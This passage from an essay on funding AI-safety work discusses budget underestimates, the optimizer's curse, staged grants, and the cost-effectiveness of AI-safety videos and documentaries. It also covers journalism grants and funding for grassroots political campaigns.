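Suppose a team has $40,000 towards a $60,000 project and asks a funder for the last $20,000. The funder thinks that the finished project would do as much good as $240,000 of its usual grants, and that an unfinished one would be worthless. If the budget is right, the $20,000 would be very well spent.

The funder then checks the budget and concludes that the project will actually cost $150,000, proportionally about the same overrun as the SB 1047 film's. After the gift, the team would still need $90,000. The funder estimates that the team has a 30% chance of raising that, compared with a 20% chance of raising $110,000 without the gift. The gift therefore adds ten percentage points to the chance of success, which is worth $24,000.

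That still seems to be more than the $20,000 the gift costs, but only because it leaves out other donors' money, which could also do good elsewhere. If those donors contribute only when they can complete the project, they will pay $27,000 on average with the gift (30% of $90,000) and $22,000 without it (20% of $110,000). Counting the extra $5,000 turns the apparent gain into a loss of $1,000.

The table compares this with two other uses of the money. For the third row, the funder believes an edited sample would be worth $12,000 if the project went no further. For the last row, the funder assumes a conditional pledge is half as effective as cash at attracting other donors, because the team cannot spend it until the condition is met.

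| Use of the $20,000 | Chance that the project is finished | Average gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Give nothing | 20% | $0 |
| Give it towards the whole project | 30% | −$1,000 |
| Pay for a sample that is useful by itself | 30% | +$7,400 |
| Pledge it once others commit the remaining $90,000 | 25% | +$6,500 |

These results depend heavily on the guessed chances. If the ordinary gift raised the chance of success to 35%, it would gain $6,500 instead of losing $1,000. The conditional pledge is less sensitive to these guesses because the funder pays only when the project can be finished. In this example, it is worthwhile if it improves the team's chances at all.

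### Why the cheapest proposals disappoint

A funder who receives many proposals is especially likely to choose one whose budget is too low. Suppose ten teams propose equally good projects that will each cost $100,000. Each team's budget is independently and equally likely to be $60,000, $80,000, $100,000, $120,000 or $140,000, so the budgets are right on average. But the lowest of the ten will average about $62,000, and a funder who always picks it will face a typical overrun of 61%. With only three teams, the lowest budget averages $76,000 and the overrun is 32%.

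Decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. People who choose the option with the highest estimated value tend to pick one that was overestimated, even if the estimates are right on average. Having more proposals to choose from makes the shortfall between estimate and result larger, though it can also give the funder a better project.

The funder can correct for this by moving each estimate towards the average for similar projects before comparing them, much as Kahneman and Tversky recommend for forecasts. If similar projects cost $100,000 on average, and about half of the variation between budgets reflects real differences in cost, the funder should expect a $60,000 proposal to cost $80,000. That proposal may still be the best choice, since some teams really are cheaper. If applicants also tend to underestimate their costs, the funder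 has to raise all the estimates.

Estimates of benefit need the same treatment. The first appeal for "Making God" gave eight million viewers as its conservative scenario. That is less than four cents a viewer at $293,046, and about 18 cents at $1.4 million. But the scenario assumed that a streaming service would buy the film after a festival, and the appeal put acceptance rates at its target festivals at 1% to 3%. If the film had a 3% chance at each of the three festivals named, and their decisions were independent, its chance of getting into at least one would be just under 9%. If a sale depended on getting in, the expected cost at $1.4 million would be about $2 a viewer.

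That figure is probably too pessimistic, because a well-made film with famous interviewees has better odds than the average entry, and a streaming service could buy it without those festivals. Even so, the estimates range from four cents to $2, so a funder comparing the film with other projects should give the first figure little weight.

### Why applicants ask for too little

Most low budgets are probably honest mistakes. As a grantmaker, Hazell was wary of being misled but found that the vast majority of people were relatively honest. Funders nonetheless give applicants several reasons to keep a request small.

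Apart Research lost a grant partly because it asked for too much, and Manifund's regrantors mostly make small grants. An applicant who knows this may ask for what the funder usually gives instead of what the work costs. Public comments can add to the pressure to ask for less. Marcus Abramovitch and Tristan Williams both supported "Making God" on its Manifund page but called it expensive.

Founders also leave out their own pay. Bahar reports that directors and producers are often the first to give up or postpone part of their fees. When they replied to Trazzi, Axiotes and Narouei had taken $70,000 in combined salaries since March 2025 and postponed another $40,000. Postponed pay is still a cost, so a funder should add it to the total. A volunteer editor may fall ill or find a paid job, so a budget that relies on donated work should include the price of a replacement.

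An applicant may also understate the cost deliberately, expecting that funders will be reluctant to abandon a half-finished project. A funder usually cannot distinguish this from optimism from the budget alone, but it can ask for the original budget and final cost of the applicant's last project, and for permission to contact whoever paid the difference.

Raising every low budget to the correct level would reward applicants who understate their costs. A team that asked for $60,000 and received $100,000 would get as much as one that honestly asked for $100,000, and would have a better chance of being selected. The funder can reduce this advantage by ranking proposals on its own estimate of their cost and telling applicants that it does so. It should also be willing to fund the full amount, or founders will continue to ask for less.

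### When the team comes back for more

Money already spent should not affect a decision about what to do next, because neither continuing nor stopping will recover it. The sunk-cost fallacy is continuing so that the money won't seem wasted. A donor who gave $20,000 to a film may feel that another $20,000 would rescue the first gift, but should consider only whether the second gift would do more good there than elsewhere.

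Past spending matters when it has reduced the work that remains. Suppose a funder that could pay for all of "Making God" valued the finished film at $650,000. If it had known in April 2025 that the total would be $740,000, it should have refused. By mid-2025 the team had spent about $140,000 and needed another $600,000, including marketing. Finishing the film had become worthwhile, because the remaining cost was less than the film's value to the funder. A low first budget can therefore get a project funded even by people who reason correctly at every stage, and only a good estimate before the first grant protects them from this.

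The estimate of the remaining cost can also be wrong. When the makers answered Trazzi later that year, they had spent about $300,000, and their $1.4 million plan required another $1.1 million. The remaining cost had almost doubled while the team was working. Part of the increase came from the move to a more ambitious film, but the funder in this example should have stopped or asked for the cheaper version, despite the 50 hours of footage the team already had.

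A funder can prepare for a team returning for more money by recording, when it makes the first grant, the most it would pay in total and the estimated cost of the remaining work. If the team returns after spending $50,000 of a $150,000 budget, it should need about $100,000 more. If it needs $180,000, the funder should treat the request as a new application and ask someone who did not approve the first grant to assess it.

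## What small and staged funding produces

A team that has to ask donors for more money every few months may start choosing projects that make asking easier. This could change its work in four ways:

- It may prefer short projects that end with something donors can see, such as a video or a weekend course, to research that takes years.
- It may keep starting pilots and neglect the upkeep of what it has already built.
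- Its founders may have to be people who can afford to work unpaid.
- Its staff may spend time raising money that they would otherwise spend on the project.

The record of what small donors have funded can't confirm any of this. Large foundations often turn down new teams and weaker ideas, which leaves small donors to consider them. A new team would probably start with a short project whoever funded it, and if projects on small grants achieve less, the reason may be that small donors had weaker proposals to choose from.

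A donor can learn more about the effects of funding by following the same team as its funding changes. AI Safety Camp, for example, cut stipends when money was short but still ran three-month projects. Donors can also compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one, since the two groups should be about equally good. Suppose 20 teams just above the cut-off received $50,000 each and 20 just below it relied on small donations. If 12 of the first group and four of the second are doing long-term research two years later, the size of the grant is a likely reason. Funders could make this comparison from their own records.

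### Short projects and neglected upkeep

The typical regrant on Manifund is about $6,000, which pays for 150 hours of work at $40 an hour. That isn't enough time for a long research programme, so the recipient has to choose a short project or find more money.

Several regrantors can solve this problem by funding the same team. In August 2023 four of them gave the research group Timaeus $143,000, enough for almost 3,600 hours at the same rate. According to Manifund, this was the first funding Timaeus received, and the group later merged with Resolution, which received Coefficient's $160 million grant. Small donors can therefore start long-term research. But Manifund chose Timaeus as a success story for an appeal. It would be more useful to know how many of the research groups that regrantors backed in 2023 are still working on the same problems.

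Upkeep is harder to judge. *Volunteer projects*, a list of unpaid work that supports the AI-safety field, includes a regularly updated dataset of alignment research from all the major sources. A chatbot and other projects use the dataset, which needs a maintainer. Donors may be neglecting it because maintenance is dull, or they may have decided that it isn't worth the cost. They could judge its value by asking how many people use it and what would stop working without it.

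The Survival and Flourishing Fund pays both salaries at the directory AISafety.com, so upkeep can attract money. But that is one large funder, and its support doesn't show that small donors would also fund upkeep.

Small funding might also lead a team to leave salaries out of a project's budget, as a plan from Humans in Control suggests. The campaign group, which wants to make AI safeguards an issue in the 2028 US election, put the cost of the ideal version of its student programme at $75,000. This included $25,000 for grants to campus chapters, $25,000 for training and gatherings, and the rest for travel, materials, evaluation and administration. The budget for this version had no line for salaries, and the group was raising money for its other work separately.

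Donors may find ten new campus chapters more attractive than an organiser's wages, but the chapters would get little help if the group could not pay its organisers. Programme budgets often leave out central staff, so the omission doesn't prove that the group designed the budget to please donors. A donor should ask who will run the programme and how long their pay is secure.

### Grant size and research output

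The best evidence on grant size comes from universities, and most of it favours smaller grants. *Big Science vs. Little Science* (Fortin and Currie, 2013) compared the funding of Canadian researchers in three disciplines with what they published over four years, measured by each researcher's articles, citations, highly cited articles and most cited article. Researchers with more money did only slightly better, so larger grants achieved less per dollar. Researchers whose funding increased did not reliably achieve more afterwards.

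The weak relationship is surprising because funders try to give the largest grants to the best researchers. Recipients of large grants should therefore publish more influential work even if the extra money makes no difference.

*Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2020) reviews 92 articles selected from 3,567 screened. Most of the arguments favoured spreading money among more people, and many of the empirical studies found that results level off or grow more slowly as grants get larger.

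These findings may not apply to independent groups, because universities usually pay their professors' salaries. A professor who receives $20,000 can spend it on a student or equipment and continue the work when it runs out. An independent researcher living on the same grant at $40 an hour has to stop after 500 hours. A funder with $240,000 could support three independent researchers for a year or 12 for three months. If the research takes six months to produce a first result, the three-month grants may produce nothing, while 12 professors with the same grants could continue.

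The conditions attached to a grant may matter more than its size. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) studied biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which gives scientists a lot of freedom and tolerates early failure. The paper compared them with similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary US government grants, which have shorter review cycles and more closely defined goals. The institute's scientists produced influential papers at a much higher rate, but also had more failures. The institute chose its scientists carefully and supported them generously, so the comparison can't completely isolate the effect of freedom. Still, the finding is a reason to worry about paying for research in instalments that each depend on a visible result.

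A survey of scientists who received Fast Grants for urgent Covid-19 research supports the same concern. The programme gave grants of $10,000 to $500,000 and made its first decisions within 48 hours. *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants*, by the programme's founders (Collison, Cowen and Hsu, 2021), reports that 64% of respondents said the work would not have happened without the grant. But 78% said they would change their research "a lot" if they could spend their usual funding however they liked. Much of that funding came in conventional grants, so a large grant with narrow conditions can also push people away from the work they think is best.

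The 64% figure is probably too high, because people tend to speak well of a funder who has just helped them, and some recipients might have found other money. Most recipients already had a laboratory and a salary, so the survey is good evidence that quick, modest grants can help established researchers start something new, but it provides little evidence about whether such grants can support an organisation.

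### Unpaid founders and time spent fundraising

Researchers with large grants still have to raise funds. In the Fast Grants survey, 57% of respondents said they spent more than a quarter of their time on grant applications. Independent groups that receive many small grants may spend even more.

The earlier example assumed that an application to Manifund's regrantors takes 15 hours and has a 25% chance of success. Raising $80,000 would therefore take about 53 applications and 800 hours in grants of $6,000, or 16 applications and 240 hours in grants of $20,000. The example also assumed that an application to the Transformative AI Fund for the full $80,000 takes 15 hours but has an 8% chance of success, or about 190 hours per successful grant. Reusing applications would reduce all of these figures. The time lost is a serious problem with the smallest grants, but $20,000 grants take only slightly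 more time than one large grant.

Unpaid work is common among the field's visible projects. Ellen and Linsefors ran an edition of AI Safety Camp as volunteers, and Trazzi accepted a fixed fee for a film that took almost three times as many weeks as planned. Robert Miles, perhaps the best-known maker of AI-safety videos, personally paid for the early ones and began asking for money around 2018. In a comment on *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, Miles reported receiving about $300,000 in total since then and regretted not spending more.

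Large funders also like to see some work before they pay, so founders might work unpaid at first even if small grants didn't exist. We can't tell from the surviving projects how many people never started because they had rent to pay. A funder could ask applicants how long they have worked without pay and who else they tried to recruit. If capable people repeatedly turned down a project because it offered only two months' wages, a longer grant would probably improve the team.

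### Measuring videos by the minute

Output per dollar is easier to estimate for videos than for research, because platforms record how long people watch. Chen and Abramovitch (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, compared AI-safety channels by their "quality-adjusted viewer-minutes" per dollar. They multiply the number of views by the length of the video and the share that people watch, then apply three weights:

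- **Audience:** A person chosen at random from the world's population counts as 1. People with more influence or a better chance of working on AI safety count for more, and most channels should score between 1 and 10.
- **Fidelity:** This is how well a video conveys something important, compared with an average video by Miles, which scores 1.
- **Alignment:** This is how close the message is to the one the person doing the scoring most wants viewers to hear. It runs from −1 for the opposite message to 1 for a perfect match.

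Suppose 100,000 people each watch a third of a 12-minute video, for a total of 400,000 minutes. With an audience weight of 4, fidelity of 0.5 and alignment of 0.75, that becomes 600,000 adjusted minutes. If the video cost $5,000, it produced 120 adjusted minutes per dollar.

Chen and Abramovitch estimate that good channels produced about 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. Channels that earned money from their videos did best, as did well-made videos of five to 30 minutes. By comparison, a dollar would buy about eight unadjusted minutes of YouTube advertising, or pay someone on the world's average income to watch for ten minutes.

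The study counts unpaid work as a cost, valued at what the creator could have earned elsewhere. It then subtracts a channel's advertising and sponsorship revenue from its costs, which can distort the ranking. The podcast Cognitive Revolution had estimated costs of $750,000 and revenue of $500,000, leaving a net cost of $250,000. If its revenue rose to $740,000 with the same audience, its minutes per dollar would rise 25-fold. It would then look like an excellent place to donate even though it would need almost no donations.

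### What the creators disputed

In the comments on *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, several creators corrected its figures. The study had estimated that Trazzi's short TikTok clips produced 18 minutes of viewing per dollar before any weighting. Trazzi supplied viewing data that raised this to 160, even with Abramovitch's higher cost estimate. Miles argued that the study overstated his funding by a factor of 3.3 and left out most of his viewers by not counting his appearances on another channel, Computerphile. Together, these corrections would make his work at least 12 times as cost-effective. Chen replied that the $1 million cost estimate was meant to include unpaid work. If that estimate is right, the additional viewers still improve the result about fourfold.

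Errors in the data are easier to fix than disagreements over the weights. Abramovitch gave Trazzi's TikTok clips a combined weight of 0.1, arguing that short videos reach a much less valuable audience and that clips from other people's podcasts convey a message poorly. Trazzi first proposed 2, then lowered it to 1 after another commenter doubted that people scrolling through TikTok engage properly with what they watch. At 160 minutes per dollar, the clips produce 16 adjusted minutes per dollar with Abramovitch's weight, far fewer than a good channel produces, and 160 with Trazzi's, which is within a good channel's range.

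The audience weights also reflect a narrow sample. Abramovitch asked about 50 people to name AI-safety video-makers. Everyone mentioned Miles, and three said they worked in AI safety because of Miles. Abramovitch met all but four of the respondents at Manifund's workspace, Mox, or at a regular social event. Their answers are useful evidence about recruiting researchers, but a campaigner trying to reach voters in Ohio would have to ask different people.

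Counting minutes also favours longer videos. One commenter ranked the channels by views per dollar, and Trazzi's TikTok clips came first with 217, followed by the channel AI in Context with 36 and the animation studio Rational Animations with 5. Neither ranking is obviously right. A viewer's first minute may be worth more than their hundredth, which would support counting views. But Drew Spartz, who runs the channel AI Species, pointed out that advertisers pay 10 to 100 times less for short-form views and that short videos rarely persuade people to do anything.

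Donors can affect what creators make by choosing whether to reward views or minutes watched. Rewarding views gives a creator with three months' money a good reason to make dozens of clips, while rewarding minutes makes an hour-long interview more attractive. Paying for actions viewers take would change the work again. The YouTube channel Siliconversations asked viewers to email their political representatives, and 80,000 views led to about 2,000 emails, or one for every 40 views. Trazzi thought this worked because the whole video was about sending the email. But 2,000 similar emails may influence a politician less than a few visits from constituents.

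A donor considering a new channel should expect less than the published averages, because the study mostly covers channels that survived. If one new channel in four reaches 120 minutes per dollar and the rest find almost no audience, equal grants to all four would average about 30 minutes per dollar. Some good channels also take years to grow, so early results would understate the value of funding them.

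Chen and Abramovitch had a stake in the result because Manifund had funded popular video projects and was considering a fellowship for creators. Chen disclosed this at the start of the study. Together they spent the equivalent of about a quarter of a full-time job on it, and Abramovitch was unpaid. Chen said they published before everyone had replied because waiting would have delayed the project too long. Making the spreadsheet public let others find its mistakes, but a donor who saw only the first version would have been badly misled about some channels.

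### The SB 1047 film by the same measure

People watched the SB 1047 film for about 2,500 hours (150,000 minutes) on YouTube. At $157,000, that is just under one minute per dollar. The table compares this with other estimates from *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* and its comments, before any quality weights.

| Project | Minutes watched | Cost used | Minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
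| SB 1047 film | 150,000 | $157,000 | 0.96 |
| Miles's channel, first estimate | 31.6 million | $1 million | 32 |
| Trazzi's TikTok clips, corrected | 4.15 million | $26,000 | 160 |
| *Writing Doom*, a 27-minute fictional film | 4.56 million | $20,000 | 228 |

The comparison with *Writing Doom* is the closest because the two films are almost the same length. The figure for *Writing Doom* assumes that viewers watched a third of the film on average. Its $20,000 cost is the amount of a prize the film won, and would be higher if it included the director's time. Including Trazzi's unpaid weeks would similarly raise the SB 1047 film's cost to about $182,500 and reduce its result to 0.8 minutes per dollar.

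The SB 1047 film could reach 150 adjusted minutes per dollar only with an extraordinary audience. It would need a combined quality weight of 157. With a fidelity of 0.5 and perfect alignment, each viewer would have to count as much as 314 average people, three times the top of the normal range.

The film may have had viewers like that, since a documentary about an AI bill is most likely to interest people who work on AI policy. One legislator who changed position after watching it could matter more than all the other viewers, but the measure would not capture this unless someone had asked. It also excludes other platforms, conference screenings, later viewing and the film's use as a historical record. These benefits could justify the cost, but a donor would need evidence of them, such as requests from legislative staff or a later bill whose drafters had used the film.

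Nobody can tell how much staged funding affected the result. Late funding contributed to the documentary's release seven months after the veto, when fewer people were thinking about the bill. But a policy documentary might have attracted a small audience in any month. A fair test would compare it with similar films released promptly.

"Making God" has no viewing figures yet. At a cost of $1.4 million, it would need 210 million minutes of viewing to reach 150 minutes per dollar before weighting. If viewers watch a third of a 90-minute film on average, that means seven million people, close to the eight million in its first appeal. The more expensive plan could therefore perform well if a large streaming service buys the film, and very badly if none does.

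### Larger sums for media

Tani reported in October 2026 that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit, aims to give newsrooms and new media ventures at least $10 million by the end of 2027. *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) describes the center's first two grants, $250,000 to National Public Radio's Power and Influence team and $480,000 to "Machine Gods", a video show by the journalists Casey Newton and Kevin Roose. Both are much larger than the usual Manifund grant.

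"Machine Gods" comes out twice a week, so its makers can learn from their audience as they go, unlike the makers of a single film. If the grant pays for a year of hour-long episodes and viewers watch a third of each, about 35,000 views per episode would produce 150 minutes of viewing per dollar. With any other funding, more views would be needed to reach that figure.

The programme was still open in early December, with a deadline of 11 December 2026. It covers reporting on subjects including AI companies, lobbying, policy, AI incidents and the effect of AI on jobs. Tarbell supports organisations, teams and series, so a lone film-maker would probably have to present a film as part of a larger venture. Recipients keep editorial control.

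Small donors provide almost none of Tarbell's money. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* records 17 grants worth $25,993,457, of which Coefficient Giving provided 89% and Jaan Tallinn 8%. Seven individuals gave a total of $39,193, or 0.15%, including one gift of $50. Small donors also commented publicly on Tarbell's work. Marius Hobbhahn recommended $10,000 after finding that Tarbell's journalists asked better questions and made fewer mistakes than many senior colleagues. Abramovitch gave $7,500 but worried that the organisation was growing quickly without being especially cost-effective, while admitting to having done few calculations.

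Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* describes attacks on Tarbell's links to donors and investors, and Tarbell's reply that it keeps funding separate from what its journalists write. Readers can judge individual articles for accuracy, but they can't see which stories an editor decided not to pursue. AI companies also fund newsrooms. Tofel's *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI has given US newsrooms $25 million in cash over the last few years, along with other large gifts.

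Some of the new money is meant for newcomers. Mox has proposed a three-month, full-time paid fellowship for 20 AI-safety video-makers, arguing that a dollar spent on such videos buys about 120 minutes of viewing. The pay would let people without savings take part. But the estimate is based on existing videos, and three months may not be long enough for a beginner to find an audience. Funding five of the fellows for another year would test the programme much more fairly than judging all 20 by their first few videos.

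Manifund's Trace database makes it easier to see which kinds of work attract large grants. It covers over 4,500 AI safety grants totalling $2.8 billion, an average of about $620,000. That average is a poor guide to what a typical recipient gets. Tarbell's 17 grants average $1.5 million, though seven were for less than $11,000.

Trace's subject labels need even more care. Manifund warns that AI assigned most of them and that some funders' totals are guesses. Trace labels an $807,000 grant from Tallinn to Tarbell as training and several small gifts to Tarbell as advocacy. Someone who added up the labels might conclude that small donors prefer advocacy and large ones prefer training, when both funded the same organisation. Checking the labels on a random sample of grants would be sensible before using Trace to compare subjects.

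### The dispute over underfunded campaigning

*AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026) argues that grassroots campaigns, which organise ordinary people to contact politicians, hold events and persuade others, have received far too little money compared with the rest of the AI-safety field. Vael Gates, who founded Humans in Control and led it until August 2026, thinks the shortage gets groups so used to saving money that they fail to act when they have a chance to achieve something ambitious. Gates wants new funding to arrive within weeks because the opportunity to slow down AI may be short.

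A lack of money could plausibly make a group with two months' runway hold back. If hiring a hall for $5,000 could mean losing an organiser, the group might cancel a meeting that would have brought in hundreds of volunteers. But a group may also hold back because it has few volunteers or doubts the plan. Gates's article consists mostly of the groups' own summaries, which nobody checked independently. A donor could ask a group to name two or three actions it abandoned for lack of money, with the date and cost of each, then offer to fund the next one.

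Grantmakers' backgrounds may explain part of the shortage. People who have worked in research can judge a technical proposal more easily than a plan to recruit parents in small towns. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues more broadly that AI-safety work traditionally excluded the public by design. If grantmakers' backgrounds are the main problem, funders could hire experienced political organisers to assess organising proposals, since telling the existing grantmakers to approve more of them would not help much.

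Others doubt that campaigning works well enough to deserve more money. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, points out that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, and thinks public pressure could have an enormous effect if people treated the issue as a priority. A campaign therefore has to make people care more about something they already believe, which counts of rallies or new members don't measure. Surveys in similar towns with and without a local group would be more informative, but a small group could not afford them alone.

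Recent events make the effect of campaigning especially hard to measure. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, attribute part of the political backlash against AI companies to a series of incidents involving AI systems. Public concern might have risen just as much without grassroots groups, but organised volunteers may have helped turn that concern into calls and votes.

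AI-safety donors did have plenty of money for elections by October 2026, when *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported on their contributions. According to Hashim and Irwin, Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in spending, and Public First, which Anthropic backs, gave another $3 million to support the congressional candidate Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047. That $3 million is 40 times the cost of Humans in Control's ideal student programme.

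Their opponents' experience suggests that AI-safety donors should not count on money to buy policy. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict AI regulation, launched with more than $100 million. It spent $8.2 million against one congressional candidate, Alex Bores. He lost, but the candidate who beat him later supported "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

Some funders also fear that supporting partisan groups would turn the other party against AI safety. *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, 2026) replies that politicians are more likely to give way when partisan critics attack an unpopular policy, citing President Trump's retreat on tariffs. A few chosen examples can't establish how voters will react to AI, and an issue may become partisan after a funder has committed money. The risk is greater for organisations that advise both parties,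 because one controversial grant could damage their other work. Supporting groups on both sides, which garrison also favours, would reduce that risk but not remove it.

US law limits what many donors can pay for. Ordinary charities, known as 501(c)(3) organisations, may do some lobbying but may not support or oppose candidates. 501(c)(4) organisations can lobby freely and take some part in elections, but donors generally can't deduct their gifts. A private foundation that usually funds research faces further restrictions on paying for lobbying. Part of the shortage may therefore come from legal caution, which also contributed to the Long-Term Future Fund's closure.

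A campaign group can make itself easier to fund by separating public education from lobbying and election work in its budget, and by having a lawyer check the division before applying for a grant. This may take a noticeable share of the money if the group raises only $75,000. Donors who support several such groups could pay for one lawyer to advise them all.
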